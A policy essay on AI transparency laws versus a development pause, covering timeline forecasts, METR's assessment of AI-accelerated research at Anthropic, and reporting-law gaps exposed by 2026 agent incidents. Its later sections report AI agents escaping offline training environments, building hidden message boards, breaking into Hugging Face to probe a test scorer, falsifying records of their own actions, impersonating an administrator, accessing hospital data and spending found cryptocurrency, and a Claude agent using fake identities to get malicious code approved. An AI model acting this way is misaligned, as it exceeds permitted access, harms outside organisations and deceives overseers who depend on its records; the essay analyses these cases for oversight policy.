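In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. New capabilities take time to change the economy because companies must build products around them, reorganize work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor call better transparency "unconditionally helpful" because it reduces risk whether or not superintelligence is coming.

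Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm when something goes wrong. Their list of measures includes early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. The alternative is nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses or a ban on models whose weights anyone can download. Such limits might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be a normal technology, the limits would concentrate the market, and many products would share the flaws of a few models.

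They also object to basing a halt on estimates of catastrophic risk. An insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but there is no past record or precise model for AI catastrophe. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that a government measure is extraordinary, and therefore harder to justify, if it restricts activity because of harm that has not yet occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A halt would meet at least the first condition, though a treaty ratified by legislatures would avoid the last. They add that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military force, and that it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, but pause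 advocates answer that advanced chips are one.

People with much shorter timelines also support disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. They later wrote an essay with their critics, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). At the time, their median forecasts for AI that can do virtually everything people can do fell between 2030 and 2035. Both groups wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, auditors to examine models during and after training, and governments to build the expertise to follow the industry. They also agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

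That last point gives supporters their best argument about timing, because disclosure could help show which camp is right. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. Four months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization that will study the prospects of such self-improvement and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. If AI systems began to speed up AI research dramatically, the first signs would probably appear inside the companies, where outsiders cannot see them without disclosure.

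The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes much of the normal-technology view. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI must spread slowly or that strict speed limits constrain its progress. The group supports disclosure but does not think it is enough. In *Only the US can make us ready for AGI* (2025), its first recommendation to companies is to coordinate with each other and with governments to stop the race toward superintelligence. Planning and transparency are its "backup recommendation".

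The group also expects disclosure to weaken when it matters most. Under European rules, a company reports on a model when it puts the model on the European market. As AI becomes able to do AI research, a company may earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. Fewer releases would mean fewer reports, and a company close to superintelligence might not fear a fine. This is conjecture about how companies will behave, but the reporting duty does have this gap, and California's confidential summaries on internal use cover only part of it. Even if transparency rules help on every timeline, they may help too little if transformative AI arrives within years.

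### Holding companies to their word

By 2025, several leading companies had voluntarily published safety policies, but these promises were unreliable. *Only the US can make us ready for AGI* notes that xAI had no official policy until that summer and that Anthropic had retreated from an original commitment. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presents the law as a way to make such commitments enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) adds that a legal duty would prevent companies from withdrawing disclosures as their models become more powerful. It would also make lying about compliance illegal, so existing whistleblower protections could cover an employee who exposed the lie.

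Publication also lets critics find weak plans. The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who takes short timelines seriously, argues in *What's the short timeline plan?* that companies should publish detailed plans, leaving out secret information, so that governments, academics and civil society can improve them. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites one such criticism from Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses companies' safety work. He noted that Anthropic had no plan to reach by 2026 the security that human-level AI would require, although Amodei predicted such AI by then.

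Pause advocates and other critics reply that a company may keep its promises but have promised very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that nothing in SB 53 stops a developer from declaring that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If a company identifies a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, the act obliges it to reduce that risk only if its own framework requires it. These criticisms are based on the text of the law and do not show how companies behave in practice. A developer that published such a declaration might lose customers or staff.

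The record of disclosure in other fields is mixed. Stanford Law School observes that environmental impact statements have not stopped ecological decline and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure does not solve large problems by itself, though it may still have had some effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as cases where public rules supported both safety and innovation. But building codes and seat belt rules work mainly by setting requirements for the product, so they are better evidence for safety standards than for disclosure.

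### Building the capacity to inspect

Any stricter regime, including a halt, needs people who can examine AI systems and judge what companies tell them. Supporters argue that transparency laws start to create this workforce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors with secure access to non-public information check developers' safety claims and evaluate their practices against standards. This work would give auditors experience that governments could draw on in an emergency.

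*Only the US can make us ready for AGI* similarly argues that a company that has already written down its security measures and forecasts can hand them over at once, even if the law that required them has lost its force. The alternative, in the essay's account, is a midnight phone call to a president who has had no time to prepare. MIRI's treaty draft also recommends early disclosure to officials.

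Pause advocates' strongest objection here is that these measures may come too late. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 813, that would have the state certify independent organizations by January 2028 to test frontier models, as The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported in September. Illinois's audits also begin in January 2028. Both dates would be too late if superintelligence arrived in 2027, though that arrival is only a forecast. Testing models also gives inspectors only some of the skills they would need to enforce a halt, because they would have to find chips and hidden data centers as well.

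Independence is another difficulty. The Next Web reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents. Evaluators also need companies' permission to publish. In *total research transparency would be nice*, someone who ran a long public-information project on loss-of-control risk complains that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to release. People also move between oversight work and the companies. Ziosi and colleagues list, among the Carnegie report's writers and advisers, one person who now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. The state is gaining expertise, but it has to compete for it with the companies it oversees.

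### What can pass now, and what it might displace

Supporters' most practical argument is that legislators will pass disclosure rules but not a ban. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had disagreed about the bill, wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They favored transparency because it has fewer downsides than other regulation and is more likely to win wide support. They wanted companies to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability. This would have gone further than SB 53, which doesn't require public reports until a model is released.

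Supporters have largely been right about the politics. SB 53 became law a year after the veto, and New York and Illinois followed. The advocacy group Encode quoted Geoffrey Hinton and the head of an AI company among the supporters. CSIS sees signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks even though the political climate has turned against regulation. Stanford Law School offers a less flattering explanation, that disclosure requires some money and attention from companies but does not threaten their business. Amodei himself describes transparency laws and similar early measures as "not enough", though for some years they seemed all that was possible.

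Critics worry that a weak law can take the place of a strong one. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned against copying SB 53 into federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update its rules, but Congress may need years to change a statute even when most people agree on the change. The group argued that a federal law would need independent verification, minimum safety standards, an agency able to revise the rules, and emergency powers. Without them, Congress could lock in a low standard while the technology advanced. If the law also overrode state rules, known as preemption, states could not set a higher standard.

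Congress has passed no such law, so the prediction remains untested, but there is evidence of pressure in that direction. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that the White House regarded SB 53 as another reason to block state AI regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal proposal from OpenAI and finds that it develops preemption in far more detail than measurement methods, danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess models.

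The states provide evidence both for and against the claim that weaker laws displace stronger ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised New York's RAISE Act for banning the release of dangerous models, but Governor Hochul had the ban removed. California's weaker law, SB 53, seems to have displaced it, although Hochul might have vetoed the stronger bill even without SB 53, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. But Illinois added independent audits to the California model, and California's legislature returned to the subject with SB 813 within a year. In at least those two states, legislators were still interested in AI safety after a disclosure law had passed. AI companies seem to have expected this, since Albergotti reports that they opposed SB 53 as a first step toward heavier regulation. So far, though, the later state laws have added more checking but no power to stop a model.

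## How soon might transformative AI arrive, and how much does the argument depend on it?

A government that starts with disclosure rules and adds stricter ones later needs several years to do so. Forecasters disagree about whether it has that long. Their estimates of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades, largely because they are predicting different things.

### Recent forecasts

The latest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The institute also questions superforecasters, who earned that name through accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

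The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey conducted from April 20 to May 11. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median estimate of the chance was 80 percent among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

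The 2050 date, like the experts' 25 percent chance of arrival by 2039 and 75 percent chance by 2065, assumes that such a system arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives overall chances of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but a one-in-five chance of arrival within 13 years sounds less reassuring than the 2050 date alone.

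Another answer from the same panel suggests that society could change sooner. Experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. AI also came close to one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey had closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

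Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the public does. In August 2026 the company put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026, a Korean summary of the study). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but 5 percent of US workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. Staff may be better informed because they work with unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company.

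The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* reported that in the first quarter of 2026 the group moved its headline median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his own from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group shortened its timelines slightly further in the Q2.5 update.

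MIRI gives a loose range of a year or two to about two decades in "The Problem", but no median. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* adds Eliezer Yudkowsky's guess that superintelligence needs between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Nobody knows how long an innovation of that size will take, so the guess is compatible with almost any date.

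### Why the dates differ by decades

| Who | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a leading company values above all its human software engineers | Mid-2028, since moved slightly earlier |
| Anthropic staff | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030, according to 91% |
| US adults | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030, according to 39% |
| MIRI | AI more capable than any human | Possibly within one or two years of December 2024, probably within two decades |
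| Superforecasters | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel of experts | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

A person could consistently hold most of these views at once, because they concern different milestones. The software milestone is in a field where AI is already strong, and it has to satisfy only one company. A Nobel-level discovery requires one great success in one subject. The panel's milestone requires success in every occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay it for years. It also requires that a product be on sale at a limited price and that most panelists agree it qualifies.

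Those extra conditions matter little to a pause advocate. A company could keep a superhuman system for its own research, at fifty times the cost of human labor, and the system would not count under the panel's question. For the danger that MIRI describes, the better measure is when AI can take over AI research. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to follow quickly after that. But someone who expects chip shortages, slow experiments or a lack of data to hold research back could accept that an Automated Coder will arrive in 2028 and still expect superintelligence to come decades later.

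Forecasts also change a lot. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, nearly all the forecasters it tracks who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them sooner. They were reacting to much of the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that many independent judgments would be, though the news since then has pointed clearly in one direction.

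### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

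The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but its staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

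*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

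There are several reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. The graph could also reasonably be read as a one-time jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, as dprkay (2026) argued on the forum LessWrong in *dprkay's Shortform*. That would still be an acceleration, but extrapolating from it would be less alarming.

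Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if the headline figure is right. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If the total doubles from 2 to 4 while compute still contributes 1, methods must contribute 3, three times as much as before.

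Better methods require both labor and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important and experiment compute follows its previous trend, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so tripling that rate takes about 3² = 9 times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times the labor, but she raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. These numbers depend on a very simple model, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

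They are also far above what outsiders believed earlier in the year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that labor had sped up about 1.55 times and considered a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. It estimated that a fourfold speed-up would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, close to the 1.8 that METR's figures imply. Its author said that believing in such a speed-up would cut the median time to an Automated Coder from 4 years to about 1.3. By this reasoning, METR's finding should shorten timelines considerably, unless AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR guessed.

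Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. In another, by the writer Benjamin Todd, AI leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but it also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Extrapolations from one unusual year can easily fail. For example, Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. It is uncertain whether Anthropic can sustain that rate.

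Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and that the company said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic's public risk report in August was also more reassuring than the company's own documents supported. It said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

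Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. The company can meet it by observing such a pace or by expecting one. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thought it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. So the company most closely involved now plans for AI-driven acceleration, which is good evidence against dismissing short timelines but does not establish a date for superintelligence.

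### How many rounds of lawmaking are left?

California's recent history gives a rough measure of how long it takes to put AI legislation in place. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about 15 months after the governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Stronger provisions take longer. Independent audits, which SB 1047 would also have required, will not begin until January 2028, in Illinois, 39 months after the veto.

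The last column of the table adds the invented assumption that each complete 15-month cycle has an independent 20 percent chance of producing stop power. The chance of at least one success in *n* cycles is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Years until arrival | 15-month cycles | 39-month cycles | Chance of stop power in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 59% |
| 10 | 8 | 3.1 | 83% |
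| 25 | 20 | 7.7 | 99% |

If transformative AI is two years away, a legislature can finish one quick law but has no time to correct a mistake in it. If it is five years away, the legislature can pass a disclosure law, study the results and strengthen the law two or three times. If it is 25 years away, starting with transparency looks reasonable even if the first several attempts at something stronger fail.

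These figures are probably too optimistic about legislatures. The 15 months exclude the time California spent on SB 1047 before the veto, and neither cycle gave any official the power to stop a model. Congress usually moves more slowly than a state, and a treaty would take even longer. The attempts are also not independent. If there is a 50 percent chance that lawmakers will refuse to grant the power to stop a model for as long as the industry opposes it, even 20 cycles cannot raise the chance of success above about 50 percent.

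### Which premises depend on the date?

If superintelligence is 25 years away, the claim that disclosure will fail for lack of time is much weaker, because officials could learn from many incidents and auditors could gain decades of experience. It is also much harder to argue that nothing milder than a halt would work, because licensing, security standards and independent testing all improve with practice.

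Other parts of the argument do not depend on the date. A report to an official who has no power to order a halt will be as useless in 2050 as in 2028. MIRI's claim about extinction is conditional on present methods, so its reasoning will still apply in 2050 if nobody has solved alignment by then. More time helps only if researchers use it to move beyond those methods before the people working on capabilities build transformative AI. Twenty-five years is a long time in computer science, so a late arrival should lower most people's estimate of the risk, but how much depends on how hard they think alignment is.

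A distant arrival also doesn't guarantee a long warning. If governments act only when the danger is obvious, and it becomes obvious two years before superintelligence, they have time for one cycle of lawmaking, whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2050. MIRI points to the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* adds that even the people developing a technology can be badly wrong about how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

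People pick such stories because they are surprising, and AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. These examples show only that insiders' dates are unreliable in both directions, which is a reason to plan for a range of dates.

### Planning for an uncertain date

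A median forecast is the wrong number for deciding when to begin. A government that needs 39 months to build an inspection system should ask how likely superintelligence is within the next 39 months or so, because that is the period in which a delay could be fatal. Suppose a planner gives 80 percent weight to a slow view, with a 2 percent chance of arrival in that period, and 20 percent weight to a fast view, with a 50 percent chance. These numbers are again invented. The combined chance is

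0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116,

or about 12 percent. Nearly all of it comes from the view that the planner thinks is probably wrong, so even a skeptic about short timelines has reason to prepare for them.

How much to prepare depends on the other quantities. A measure is worth its cost if that cost is smaller than

*chance of early arrival × chance of catastrophe if it arrives × share of that risk the measure removes × size of the loss.*

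Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. Suppose also that building the ability to stop AI development would cause a loss of 0.1 units and remove a quarter of the risk, while an immediate halt would cause a loss of 3 units and remove half. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, building the ability to stop prevents an expected loss of 0.12 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 = 0.3 units, three times the loss it causes. An immediate halt prevents an expected loss of 0.6 units, a fifth of the loss it causes. At MIRI's figure of 90 percent, the halt prevents an expected loss of 5.4 units, which is more than the 3 units it causes, so the planner should start it now.

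In this example, the case for a halt depends less on when transformative AI arrives than on how dangerous it is. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 10 percent, raising the chance of early arrival from 12 to 50 percent makes the halt worth only 2.5 units, which is still less than its cost. But a planner who considers extinction ten times worse, because it also eliminates all future generations, would choose the halt even at the original 12 percent. People can therefore agree on the timeline but disagree about a halt, or the reverse.

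Preparing for a halt is easier to agree on than starting one. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* strongly supports MIRI's proposal to build an off switch soon but considers a long halt both expensive and risky. Someone with this view can wait to use the switch, provided that new evidence about the pace of AI research arrives and is good enough to act on. Much of the best current evidence is in the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena them.

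## Did the reporting rules catch the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, with little supervision. The break-ins were the first real test of California's duty to report critical safety incidents, because the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. There is no public sign that any of the break-ins became known because of this duty. People learned about them from a victim, outside researchers and companies that chose to disclose them.

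### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack on it back to May, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI intended the agents in many of these training runs to work alone and offline. On May 12, one agent left a note for others in an internal software service, and on May 26, one reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not know that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered.

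On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps it had found and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI then resumed testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that block hacking in its public products switched off. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks. By July 8 agents stuck on such tasks had set up a new message board and were using it to look for ways to cheat. From July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

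Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's research systems, where they went unnoticed until a security alert on July 19. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it. But the announcement came eight weeks after the first forbidden internet connection, and some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for nearly all of that time.

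### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three people to investigate: two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

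The investigators also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked. This corrected the public account from July, when the agents had seemed to be trying to steal the test answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their written reasoning assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Agents also did extensive research on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

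OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed it. The admission that staff saw warning signs in late May therefore rests on OpenAI's own account. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question.

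Within those limits, OpenAI cooperated well. It had planned a two-day visit but extended it to six days after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and they revised their report substantially as a result. OpenAI could redact anything not yet public, but METR reports that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

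The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that this concern had influenced judgment calls in the drafting, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Was OpenAI required to report it?

On August 10, two committees of the California State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

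In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) went through the law element by element. The attack injured nobody, which rules out the three categories of incident that require actual harm and leaves only the one for deception. That category applies only if a model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to elicit deception, and demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

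Whether there was deception depends on what the agents tried to hide. In July, no public account described attempts at concealment, so one could argue that the agents had simply used every available means to solve their tasks. The METR report makes deception easier to argue, because agents researched how to falsify their own records and sometimes succeeded. But they did so to fool a test scorer, and a court might not count a scorer as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The agents did evade controls such as the block on internet access, but doing so is not necessarily deceptive.

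The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, which is narrower than some reports suggested. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But that test was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets in a closed environment, and nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception, which seems the better reading.

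The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena regard the attack, with its limited costs, as far from the mass casualties or huge property damage that the law is meant to address. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" that showed loss of control was possible. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the incident met this condition.

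Arnold and Llerena conclude only that the duty is unclear, which is more cautious than Snow's answer. Snow also spoke 16 days before the evidence of falsified records was published. If the reporting period began on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, it ended on August 4, also before that evidence came out. Arnold and Llerena object that the rule is circular, because a company has to report only if certain facts are true, but establishing those facts may take the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

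Even legislators had trouble with the definition. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the reporting duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper leaves out deception, the only category that could have applied to the break-ins. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs one of the two committees, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

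The public would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and California keeps individual reports confidential. OpenAI's voluntary reports were far more detailed. According to KQED, the company also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

### The other cases

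OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. An Anthropic manager told the California hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three cases it had missed in which its models got into the systems of real organizations (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and the models continued as if they were still in an exercise. Anthropic published the cases on July 30. Supporters of transparency would hope for this kind of response, but no law required either company to act.

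In July, KQED listed Meta among the developers that had disclosed no such events, but warned that this did not prove they had none. By August 10, the OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) listed Meta among the developers involved.

In some cases, the agent deceived outsiders but not its developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an agent that created fake identities during a cybersecurity test. It used them to persuade a volunteer to approve malicious code for a public software project, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) identifies it as a Claude agent. California's deception category covers only techniques used against the developer, so it excludes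 an agent that fools a stranger into running harmful code unless someone gets hurt.

The same gap appeared when OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki in mid-May and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. Some posted under a name almost identical to an administrator's. Researchers at the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organization, found the activity in late August. Reuters, quoted by Common Dreams, reported on September 4 that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the case the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives the company's explanation that the case resembled misalignment examples it had already shared.

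Europe's rules have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen days. A wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of these categories.

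On September 16 OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). A month later the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an unreleased model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online. In a third, a model looking up public data got into an organization's internal systems and changed them. All three happened in June, and OpenAI rated the first and third "critical".

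The table gives the delay between each event and its disclosure where both dates are at least roughly known. The disclosure date for the message boards is the date of a conference talk in which, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first described them.

| Case | When it happened | When the company or others noticed | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' message boards at OpenAI | From May 12 | OpenAI staff, late May | August 5 | 12 weeks |
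| German wiki | From mid-May | Researchers, late August; OpenAI, some weeks before September 4 | September 4 | 16 weeks |
| Hospital bed data | June | Not known | Mid-October | 15 to 20 weeks |
| Cryptocurrency payment | June 26 | OpenAI, September | Mid-October | 16 weeks |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI, July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
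| False reports by an automated grader | October 6 | Not known | By October 16 | At most 10 days |

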